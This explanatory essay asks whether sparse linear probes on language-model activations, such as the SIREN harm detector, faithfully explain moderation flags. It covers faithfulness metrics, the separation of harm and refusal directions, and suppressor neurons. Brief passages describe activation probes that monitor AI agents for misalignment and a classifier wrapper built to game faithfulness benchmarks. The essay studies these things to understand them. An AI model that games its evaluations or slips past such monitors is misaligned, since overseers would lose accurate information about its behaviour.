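# Do sparse probe weights faithfully explain why content was flagged?

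## What is a sparse probe, and how does it flag content?

Content moderation means checking texts against a set of rules and acting on those that break them. Companies that offer large language models moderate both what users type and what the models answer, mostly with automatic classifiers. One common classifier is the guard model, a language model trained further on labelled examples to generate a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". A probe is a much smaller classifier that predicts a label such as harmful or safe from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text. The language model stays frozen, meaning its parameters don't change when the probe is trained.

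A sparse probe uses only a few of those internal numbers. This appeals to anyone who must justify a moderation decision, because the units the probe keeps and their weights fit on a list that looks like a reason for the flag. How well the list explains the flag depends on what the probe computes and how training selected those units.

### Layers, activations and neurons

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the residual stream as the central object of this design. The residual stream is a running total kept for each token. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back, and it does this in two parts. The attention part carries information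 from one token position to another, so the vector for "bank" can depend on an earlier "river". The feed-forward part, often called the MLP, works on each token separately.

Leaving attention aside, the update at layer $\ell$ for token $t$ is

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,a_t^{(\ell)} + b_{\text{proj}}, \qquad a_t^{(\ell)} = \sigma\!\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma(h_t^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{fc}\right).$$

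Here $h$ is the residual stream, $\gamma$ rescales it, the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. The vector $a$ holds the inner values of the feed-forward part.

An activation is the number that one coordinate of $h$ or $a$ takes on a given text. Gurnee and colleagues use the word neuron only for the coordinates of $a$. Work on moderation tends to use it for any coordinate of the internal state that a probe can take as input, including those of the residual stream. But the two kinds of coordinate differ. Because $\sigma$ acts on the feed-forward coordinates one at a time, Gurnee and colleagues think a single one is more likely to mean something on its own. No comparable operation acts on the residual stream's coordinates, and they see no reason to expect a concept to line up with one of them.

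### What a linear probe computes

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016. A linear probe has one weight per neuron. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. Since a text has many tokens and the probe must give one answer, a common choice is to average over the tokens, which researchers call mean pooling. With an added constant $b$, the version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out comes to

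$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j = b + \sum_i w_i\,\bar{x}_i,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of activations at token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens and $\bar{x}_i$ is the average activation of neuron $i$. A logistic function squeezes $s$ into a value between 0 and 1, and the system flags the text if that value exceeds a threshold. Training consists of adjusting $w$ and $b$ until the outputs match the labels of a set of example texts as closely as possible.

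The product $w_i\bar{x}_i$ is the neuron's contribution to the score. For example, suppose a probe has three neurons with weights of 2.0, −1.5 and 0.1, and a constant of −0.5. If their average activations on some text are 0.9, 0.2 and 3.0, their contributions are 1.8, −0.3 and 0.3. The score is then 1.3, which the logistic function turns into about 0.79, so the probe flags the text at a threshold of 0.5. The third neuron's weight is by far the smallest in magnitude, but it moves the score as much as the second because its activation is large. A neuron's contribution therefore depends on the text as well as on its weight, which is the same for every text.

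Averaging dilutes the signal from short harmful passages. A harmful passage of 20 tokens in a text of 2,000 makes up one per cent of the mean. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed several of their probes to avoid this by taking the highest-scoring token or short window instead. Even so, probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones until the team changed the architecture.

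### Probes in deployed moderation

The main advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra computation. The language model already computes its activations in order to answer, so the probe adds only the small sum at the end. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and found that the best ones performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

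Google DeepMind has deployed misuse probes in the user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues recommend a cascade that accepts the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to a language model. In their tests, the cascade sent about 8% of cases to the language model and made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

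Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for its Claude models. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system adds roughly 1% to the compute used, and in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same two stages for cyber misuse, with a probe on internal activations followed by a separately trained language model, and with the decision based on both. OpenAI has published a somewhat different use. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer in monitoring the company's own internal agents. This monitoring includes classifiers that, according to SecurityWeek, inspect activity at every token the model produces.

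Google DeepMind and Anthropic treat the probe as a filter that takes little compute, and they do not offer its weights as an explanation. The probes that Kramár and colleagues define can use any number of neurons. The idea of reading reasons from the weights comes from separate research on where information is located in a model.

### How a probe becomes sparse

Ordinary training leaves a nonzero weight on nearly every neuron, and a single layer has thousands of them. One remedy is an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$ to the quantity that training minimises. Moving a weight away from zero then adds $\lambda$ per unit to the penalty, however small the move, so a weight leaves zero only if this improves the fit at a faster rate. Many weights therefore end up at exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser probe. A penalty on the squares of the weights barely increases near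 zero, so it leaves many small, nonzero weights.

The other remedy is to limit the probe to at most $k$ neurons. Choosing them is hard because a layer with 2,048 neurons has more than $10^{26}$ subsets of size ten, and no known method finds the best subset quickly in general. Researchers therefore score each neuron separately and keep the top $k$. Gurnee and colleagues list three such scores from earlier work: the difference between a neuron's average activation on the two classes of text, the mutual information between its activation and the label, and the size of its weight in a probe trained with an L1 penalty. They also added two methods. The first trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats with a smaller $k$ each time. The second is an exact solver that can prove its selection optimal, but only for small $k$. With every method, they then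 train a new probe on only the selected neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed sparse probing as a way to study modern language models. They looked for more than 100 properties of text, from parts of speech to programming languages, in seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With $k = 1$, for example, they found a neuron that activates almost only on French text. They aimed to find neurons worth a closer look. They cautioned that probing "offers limited insight into causation" and that a selected neuron needs follow-up analysis before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

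### SIREN, step by step

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns the technique into a harm detector called SIREN. It attaches to a general-purpose language model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-4B or Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, without changing it. The sparse probes select which of the model's internal activations to use, and a second classifier, trained afterwards, flags the content.

SIREN runs a text through the language model and records the internal state at every layer. Jiao and colleagues consider both residual-stream and feed-forward activations. They average these over the tokens to get one vector per layer, $x_l^*$. For each layer, they train a linear probe with an L1 penalty to predict whether the text is harmful.

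The labels come from seven public safety datasets with 236,528 examples in total: ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis, Aegis-2.0, WildGuardMix, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. Some of these distinguish many kinds of harm, but Jiao and colleagues reduce the categories to two labels, harmful and safe. WildGuardMix and PKU-SafeRLHF together supply about two thirds of the examples, while OpenAI Moderation supplies only 1,344.

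The next step turns the weights into a selection. Within each layer, SIREN takes the magnitude of every neuron's weight and divides it by the sum of all magnitudes in the layer:

$$\hat{w}_{l,j} = \frac{\lVert w_{l,j}\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert w_{l,k}\rVert}.$$

The normalised values add up to 1. SIREN selects neurons in descending order of normalised weight until their total exceeds a threshold, $\eta$. For example, if a layer had six neurons with normalised weights of 0.42, 0.25, 0.14, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.03, SIREN would select the first two at $\eta = 0.6$, for a total of 0.67, and the first four at $\eta = 0.9$, for a total of 0.92. The threshold sets the share of the total weight to keep, so the number of neurons selected depends on how evenly the probe has spread that weight.

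Layers differ in how well their probes work, and SIREN takes this into account with a weight for each layer,

$$\alpha_l = \frac{f_l - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}},$$

where $f_l$ is the F1 score of the layer's probe on validation data. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are in fact harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The best layer receives a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0, so the neurons selected in the worst layer drop out of the calculation altogether.

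Finally, SIREN multiplies the activations of the selected neurons by their layer weights, joins them into one vector and feeds it to a multilayer network with two or three hidden layers, which produces the harm score. The layer probes' weights determine which neurons to keep, and the probes' F1 scores determine the layer weights, but SIREN does not use the probe weights directly to compute the harm score.

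### Detection results

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models that Alibaba and Meta built from the same language models. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| Language model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN scores higher than the guard model in every row, and on Qwen3-4B it has 14 million trained parameters against the guard model's four billion. More than half of the average margin on Qwen3-4B comes from the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, where SIREN scored 91.2 and the guard model 78.3. The guard model scored higher on ToxicChat and WildGuard. SIREN had also trained on the training portions of all seven benchmarks, whereas Jiao and colleagues ran the guard models as released. Think, a benchmark of reasoning traces that SIREN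 had not trained on, is a fairer test of generalisation, and SIREN beat the guard models there too.

SIREN works well as a detector, and combining layers clearly helps. The best single-layer probe on Qwen3-4B, near the middle of the model, reached an F1 of about 79, and SIREN as a whole scored roughly eight points higher.

### The selected neurons as a reason

Jiao and colleagues count 32,706 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. SIREN keeps 571 of them (1.75%) at $\eta = 0.6$ and 4,214 (12.9%) at $\eta = 0.9$, with only a small difference in detection performance. The total is very close to 32,768, the model's 16 layers times the 2,048 coordinates of its residual stream. The counted neurons are therefore probably coordinates of vectors of that width, rather than the inner feed-forward neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied, of which this model has 8,192 in each layer.

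Jiao and colleagues give a different estimate of the sparsity in an appendix, where they say SIREN keeps approximately 10 to 50% of the neurons in each layer for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. This cannot be right for Llama-3.2-1B at the lower threshold, since 10% of every layer would already total about 3,270 neurons, but the range may describe other models. In any case, "sparse" here means hundreds or thousands of neurons, far more than the one or two that made the early case studies so easy to interpret.

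Jiao and colleagues call the selected units safety neurons. They justify the ranking by stating that "larger magnitudes indicate higher relevance to harmfulness detection", an effect they attribute to the L1 penalty. They use the ranking to build a detector and do not propose showing it to moderators, but their statement is the kind of claim that would justify doing so.

The reviewer would open a flagged message and see rows such as "layer 9, neuron 1,204, normalised weight 0.03" (the numbers are invented), with at least 571 rows for Llama-3.2-1B. A bomb recipe and a racial slur would have the same rows in the same order, because the selected neurons and their weights don't change after training. The normalised weight records only magnitude, so the rows wouldn't show whether a neuron pushes its layer's probe towards "safe" or "harmful".

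Some of these problems are easy to fix. Multiplying each layer probe's signed weights by the message's activations would give a list of contributions specific to that message, showing whether each neuron raised or lowered the score. However, these would be contributions to the layer probes' scores, not to SIREN's. The reviewer would also still be looking at neuron index numbers. To make them informative, someone would have to establish what each neuron responds to, or replace the neurons with sparse autoencoder features, which are directions learned by a separate network and meant to represent one concept each.

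Jiao and colleagues also get a more legible output from SIREN, a harm score for each token, by skipping the averaging step and applying the final network to each token's activations separately. They present the results as word clouds of the safest and most harmful tokens across all the test texts, but the same scores could be used to colour the words of a single flagged message and show a reviewer which words scored as harmful. The colours would not explain why those words scored as harmful. The token scores are also only loosely tied to the score for the whole text, because the final network has multiple layers. With a linear probe, the score of the average would equal the average of the token scores.

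*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another way Anthropic has informed its reviewers. The method appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then judges whether the conversation involves a harmful request, names the type of harm, gives a priority score for human review, notes whether it refused, and writes one sentence on what led to the assessment. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A moderator can use Claude's one-sentence explanation immediately, but the model generated it about its own verdict, and it may or may not describe how the model reached that verdict.

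## What would the explanation have to be faithful to?

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how a character might poison a rival, and a probe flags the message. We can be certain only that the probe's score passed its threshold. If asked whether the message could cause harm, the language model might answer no but still decline to help. The company's rules might also permit violence in fiction, in which case a human moderator would have no rule to cite against the message.

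An explanation of the flag could describe four things: the probe's score, the model's harm judgment (its own verdict that a text is harmful), the model's refusal to answer, or the policy reason a person would give. An accurate account of one can be wrong about the others. A list of neurons and weights is most directly about the score. But Jiao and colleagues call SIREN's neurons "safety neurons", a name that suggests they are involved in how the model itself recognises harm, and a moderator handling an appeal needs the policy reason.

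### Faithfulness and plausibility

A persuasive explanation is also easy to mistake for an accurate one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's decision. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning that the model never used, whereas an odd-looking explanation would at least give the judge a reason to check it.

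Jacovi and Goldberg rule out several common ways of measuring faithfulness. People cannot rate how faithful an explanation is without knowing how the model works, and if they knew that, they would not need the explanation. Agreement with reasons that human annotators marked as correct does not measure faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation of a mistaken decision should look mistaken. Improved user performance is also weak evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, even though the highlights do not describe anything the model did.

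They also warn against trusting a method just because its designers call it inherently interpretable, and say that claim should be tested like any other. They expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, so they call for measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks or inputs.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two such measurements for explanations that pick out part of a text. Let $m(x)$ be the probability a classifier gives to its predicted label on text $x$, and let $r$ be the words the explanation selects. Then

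$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the selected words, so a high value means the classifier relied on them. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected words remain, so a low value is good, despite the name, though some later papers reverse the sign. If a message contains two separate threats and either would trigger a flag, an explanation that selects one of them is sufficient but not comprehensive. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) recommends reading the measures together because the selected words can be enough to produce a label that the model would have reached without them.

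In the ERASER results on movie reviews, one method scored higher on plausibility and another on faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by the classifier's attention weights and, separately, by LIME, which alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the changes in output. The attention ranking agreed better with the words people had highlighted (0.42 against 0.28, on a scale up to 1), but LIME's ranking scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness (0.19 against 0.13).

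Both measurements carry over to probes, with neurons in place of words.

### How a linear score breaks down

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A linear probe is about as simple as a model can be. Its contributions (weight times activation) and a constant, usually called the bias, add up exactly to the score, so the list of contributions is faithful to the score by construction. Anyone can check this with a calculator, which meets Jacovi and Goldberg's demand for a test, but only when the score is what's being explained.

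The weights alone are different. The example probe in the table has a bias of −1 and three neurons. The last two columns repeat the calculation against a baseline, a reference set of activations such as the averages over ordinary messages.

| Neuron | Weight | Activation | Contribution | Baseline activation | Contribution from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
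| 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The contributions sum to 2.0, and the bias lowers the score to 1.0, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.73. Sorting the neurons by weight would put neuron 1 first, but it adds only 0.2 to the score. Neuron 2 has the smallest weight but adds 2.0 because its activation is high.

Measured from the baseline, neuron 1 drops out altogether. The baseline activations give a score of 0.5, and neuron 2 accounts for the whole difference of 0.5 between that and the flagged message. The general formula is

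$$s(x) = s(r) + \sum_i w_i (x_i - r_i),$$

where $r$ now stands for the baseline activations. Lundberg and Lee derive these same contributions, $w_i(x_i - r_i)$ with the average as baseline, as the linear case of their SHAP method, on the assumption that the inputs vary independently. Their formula gives the starting value as the bias, $b$, which is right only when the weighted averages sum to zero. In the example it would give −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 instead of the true score of 1.0. The starting value has to be the baseline's own score.

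Both breakdowns are exact, but the first shows how the score came to 1.0 starting from the bias, while the second shows why this message scored higher than the baseline. The baseline in the example has a probability of 0.62, which is already above the usual threshold, so the second breakdown cannot explain why the probe flagged the message at all. To explain that, a moderator would want a baseline that the probe does not flag, such as the average over safe messages.

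The choice also affects ERASER's measurements. Setting neuron 2 to zero lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27 and removes the flag, for a comprehensiveness of 0.46. Setting it to its baseline activation lowers the probability only to 0.62, and the flag stays. Keeping neuron 2 and zeroing the others leaves the score at 1.0, because the contributions of neurons 1 and 3 cancel. Setting neuron 1 to zero gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.04.

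Even here, contributions add up on the scale of the score, not of probability. The same contribution of 2.0 that raises this message's probability from 0.27 to 0.73 would raise another's from 0.95 to 0.99. If a display showed a moderator "this neuron added 46 percentage points", that would be correct only for this message and one order of removal.

None of this makes the raw weights unfaithful to everything. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that accepted criteria of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of the criteria they examine, infidelity, asks how well an explanation predicts the change in score when someone perturbs the inputs. If $\phi_i$ is the importance value of input $i$ and $\delta_i$ the amount by which the perturbation lowers that input, infidelity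 is the average over many perturbations of

$$\Big(\Delta s - \sum_i \phi_i\,\delta_i\Big)^2,$$

where $\Delta s$ is the resulting drop in the score. Lower is better. For a linear probe, the raw weights achieve a perfect zero. Lowering neuron 2's activation from 4.0 to 3.0 lowers the score by 0.5, just as its weight of 0.5 predicts, whereas its contribution of 2.0 predicts four times too much. Comprehensiveness reverses the verdict. If each list may name only its top neuron, the weights name neuron 1 (0.04) and the contributions name neuron 2 (0.46).

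The list of weights shows how sensitive the score is to each neuron, while the list of contributions shows how much each neuron added to the score on this text. Shanklin and colleagues argue that one must decide what an explanation claims about the model before choosing how to test it. An explanation of why the probe flagged this message is a claim about the contributions.

### Where SIREN loses the exact breakdown

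SIREN uses its layer probes only to select neurons, and a second, multilayer network computes the harm score. The exact breakdown still holds for each layer probe, but no layer probe decides whether to flag content.

SIREN still offers a weaker guarantee. Its second network receives only the neurons selected using the layer probes' weights, so nothing else can affect the score except by changing those neurons' activations. DeYoung and colleagues evaluated text classifiers with a similar structure, in which one part selects passages and another predicts the label from those passages alone. They regarded these classifiers as inherently faithful and did not compute comprehensiveness or sufficiency for them. However, those classifiers select new passages for each text, while SIREN uses the same neurons for every message. The statement "the detector used only these neurons" is therefore equally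 true of the messages it flags and those it passes.

The hidden layers break the additivity within the selected set. For example, a hidden unit might output $\max(0,\, z_1 + z_2 - 1)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two activations, both equal to 1. The output is then 1, and setting either activation to zero reduces it to 0. Each activation therefore seems responsible for the full output, and the two effects sum to 2. No fixed weight per neuron can describe this, because the effect of one activation depends on the other.

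Attributions can be made to sum correctly again by using Shapley values, as Lundberg and Lee do. This rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. In the small example, each activation gets 0.5. Lundberg and Lee prove that these values are the only additive attributions meeting three conditions, one of which is that they sum to the model's output. But even the 571 neurons that SIREN keeps on Llama-3.2-1B have more than $10^{171}$ subsets, so in practice the values would have to be estimated by sampling. The estimates would also depend on the baseline, and they would come from running the second network many times, without using the L1 weights.

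Jiao and colleagues describe the layer weights as a prior on each layer's importance rather than a final weighting, and they rely on the second network to handle redundancy among the neurons. A neuron with a large weight in its layer probe may therefore matter little to the final score if another neuron in the set carries the same information.

Faithfulness also becomes harder to test. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a wrapper that detects whether a classifier's input is an ordinary text or one of the cut-down texts that ERASER's measurements require. The wrapper leaves the classifier's output unchanged on ordinary texts, but on cut-down texts it outputs whatever probability gives the best score. For attention-based explanations of movie reviews, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing classification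 performance on the original reviews. Explanations made of randomly chosen words reached 0.65. No honest developer would build such a wrapper, but the experiment shows that a classifier's behaviour on cut-down texts may tell us nothing about its behaviour on ordinary ones. A linear probe avoids this problem because it applies the same weights to every input, but a multilayer network is vulnerable to it when given inputs with hundreds of zeros, which it never received in training.

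### Recognising harm and refusing

Even a perfect breakdown of the score would not show whether the probe relies on the model's recognition of harm or on its preparation to refuse. The two usually occur together. If a model refuses every harmful request in a sample and answers every harmless one, no analysis of that sample can distinguish them.

Most research on the question uses directions. A direction is a list of numbers, one per neuron. A text's position along it is the sum of the text's activations weighted by those numbers, so a linear probe's weights are also a direction. A common way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations on one group of texts from the average on another. The cosine between two directions measures their overlap and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

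Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by adding two mismatched groups: harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. In the activations at the last token of the user's instruction, instructions grouped by whether they were harmful, including the mismatched ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model refused them. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

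Zhao and colleagues also added the harmfulness and refusal directions to the activations, one at a time. Either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals could not distinguish the two directions. They therefore appended a question to each instruction, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". On harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

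The first half of this result, the switch to "Certainly", is more informative than the second. A reader of the team's forum post pointed out that "No" is an answer to the question here, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name for a direction that brings out refusal tokens, whose meaning depends on the context. But if the direction simply pushes the model towards "No", the model would say "No" whether or not its harm judgment had changed. The switch to "Certainly" has no such simple explanation, though it has replicated unevenly. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of replies on Qwen2.5-14B and 23% on Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter comparison with random directions of equal strength, it flipped none on Llama.

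Other work supports the separation but finds that it depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers, especially the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and finds the same structure in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which the change in activations that accompanies refusal is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Harmful and harmless texts are most clearly separated at layer 9, though only weakly even there, while the change that accompanies refusal keeps growing into the late layers.

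Reblitz-Richardson compared a model's refusal direction with its direction for moral judgment, a broader concept. Both came from activations at the last token before the reply, the first using requests the model refused or answered and the second using cases it went on to approve or disapprove of. On OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the cosine between them was 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation, but two unrelated directions might well produce the same cosine. Activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so unrelated directions often overlap by chance, and the chance level (the 95th percentile for random directions) was 0.41. The test therefore could not have detected a modest overlap.

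Llama-3.1-8B had an even lower cosine, 0.08, but behaved differently in a second test. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request to the other in matched pairs (activation patching), but only along a set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral texts. The experiment measured how much of the effect of a full copy this partial copy reproduced.

| Share of the full effect carried by | OLMo-3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
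|---|---|---|
| Moral directions, on moral judgment | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Moral directions, on refusal | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| A single harm direction, on refusal | 0.33 | 0.59 |

On OLMo-3, refusal responds to little of the moral content that judgment responds to, and one harm direction does at least as well as the whole moral set. On Llama, refusal responds to the moral content about as strongly as judgment does. A cosine near zero is compatible with either case, because perpendicular directions can still depend on the same information from earlier layers. The OLMo-3 figures rest on 42 pairs, and the interval around the 0.24 runs from 0.13 to 0.41, so the existence of a difference between the models is better established than its size.

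In Reblitz-Richardson's measurements on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the harm direction had a cosine of 0.16 with refusal measured later in processing, and 0.977 with a refusal direction taken at the same token from an overlapping set of requests. The choice of texts can make harm and refusal look almost identical. A probe's training labels pose the same risk. If the model would refuse most of the texts labelled harmful, the probe can score well by detecting signs of refusal, and its weights will describe those signs.

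The distinction between harm and refusal matters in practice. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies requests by the harmfulness grouping at the end of the instruction. It correctly classified 75% of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasive wording, while Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 17.8%. Qwen2 had not refused these requests, so a probe that relied on signs of refusal would have had little to detect. Running a harm probe on Zhao and colleagues' two mismatched groups would be a useful check of whether its score follows the harm or the refusal.

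### The policy reason

A moderator explaining a flag names the rule and says what in the message breaks it. SIREN's training removed the information about which rule was broken. It used only the labels "harmful" and "safe", so it didn't reward the probes for distinguishing a threat from a recipe for a nerve agent. Jiao and colleagues leave finer categories to future work and say the method could support them.

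The models may well contain the necessary information. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. One probe per rule could therefore identify the rule for a moderator. It would not give the rest of the reason, such as why the exemption for fiction does or does not apply.

Jiao and colleagues say that SIREN maintains "policy consistency", meaning that its precision and recall stay close together on all seven benchmarks. Precision equals recall when a detector wrongly flags as many texts as it misses. This balance is useful, but a detector can have it while flagging texts for reasons that appear in no policy.

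Grading the explanation by how well it matches what the moderator would have written wouldn't help either, since this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If the probe flagged the novelist's message because of the word "poison", a faithful explanation would have to identify that word as the cause, even though the moderator would rightly consider it a bad reason.

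## Does a large weight mean a neuron carries the harm signal?

Calling the neurons with the largest weights "safety neurons" assumes that they are the ones that respond to harm. Neuroscientists have often made the same assumption about classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this assumption can be wrong even when the classifier is optimal. They imagine that a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to operate could cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

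### Weights and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter, which is a list of weights that extracts a signal from many measurements, and a pattern, which lists how strongly the signal shows up in each measurement. For a probe, the filter is the weight vector $w$, and the pattern shows how much each neuron's activation differs between harmful and safe texts.

The two come apart because a good classifier has to suppress noise as well as pick up the signal. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activations on harmful and safe texts, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix within each class, which records how much each neuron varies and how much the neurons vary together. The gap between the two average scores is $w^\top(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, and the variance of the score within a class is $w^\top\Sigma w$. The weights that make the squared gap as large as possible relative to that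 variance are, up to a scale factor,

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

This is linear discriminant analysis. If the activations in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no classifier does better, and an unpenalised logistic probe approaches the same weights as its training data grow. If the neurons are uncorrelated, each neuron's weight is the difference between its mean activations in the two classes divided by its variance, so a neuron that doesn't respond to harm gets a weight of zero. Such a neuron can still get a nonzero weight if it is correlated with other neurons.

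Suppose neuron A's activation is the sum of a harm signal (1 on harmful texts and 0 on safe ones), some noise with a variance of 1, and some further noise of its own with a variance of 0.1. Neuron B's activation consists only of the noise it shares with A. The shared noise could be how much a text talks about weapons, if harmful and safe texts do so equally often. Then

$$\mu_1-\mu_0=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}10&-10\\-10&11\end{pmatrix},$$

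and the weights come out at 10 and −10. The probe subtracts B from A, which removes the talk of weapons and leaves the harm signal with only a little noise. With equal numbers of harmful and safe texts, A alone would classify about 68% of them correctly, and A minus B classifies about 94%.

Statisticians call a variable like B a suppressor. Its weight is as large as A's, but its activation averages the same for harmful and safe texts. On a message with a lot of talk about weapons, B might have an activation of 2 and a contribution of −20. A reviewer would probably read that as strong evidence of safety, but it only cancels the 20 points that the same talk of weapons added through A. The contribution is faithful to the score but misleading about what B responds to.

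Multiplying the weights by $\Sigma$ undoes the inversion and recovers the pattern, $\Sigma w = (1, 0)$, which correctly places the harm signal in A alone. Haufe and colleagues prove a general version of this conversion. For a single probe with score $s$, it comes to

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w = \mathrm{Cov}(x, s),$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance over all texts together. A neuron's entry in the pattern is therefore the covariance between its activation and the probe's score, which anyone with the training activations can compute.

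A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the channel that carries the signal. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, one channel has all the information about the class and another has none, yet the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Both weights are positive, so their signs don't identify the suppressor either.

Removing a neuron to see what changes doesn't show whether it carries the harm signal. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how common explanation methods treat a pair of features much like A and B. Whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, the classifier gets worse if the suppressor's weight is set to zero or its values are shuffled between examples, so both tests rate the suppressor as important. The pattern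 gives it exactly zero. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and by that definition the removal tests are wrong, although they correctly show that the classifier needs B.

The difference matters most when a neuron responds to something sensitive. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that a high importance score for a protected attribute does not necessarily mean that a model uses the attribute to make its prediction. A neuron that responds to mentions of a religion might have a large weight only because it cancels noise from another neuron. This could still do harm, because the cancellation works only on average. The weight would change the score of a message that activated the religion neuron but not the other one.

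### How far apart they are in practice

Haufe and colleagues tested the argument on simulated recordings from 64 channels arranged in a square. They put the signal in the upper-left and lower-left corners and a much stronger distractor in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They trained classifiers on 100 such datasets and correlated the weights with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 for a classifier without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. Patterns computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99. All the classifiers, including the one with the L1 penalty, put large weights in the upper-right corner, which contained the distractor but no signal.

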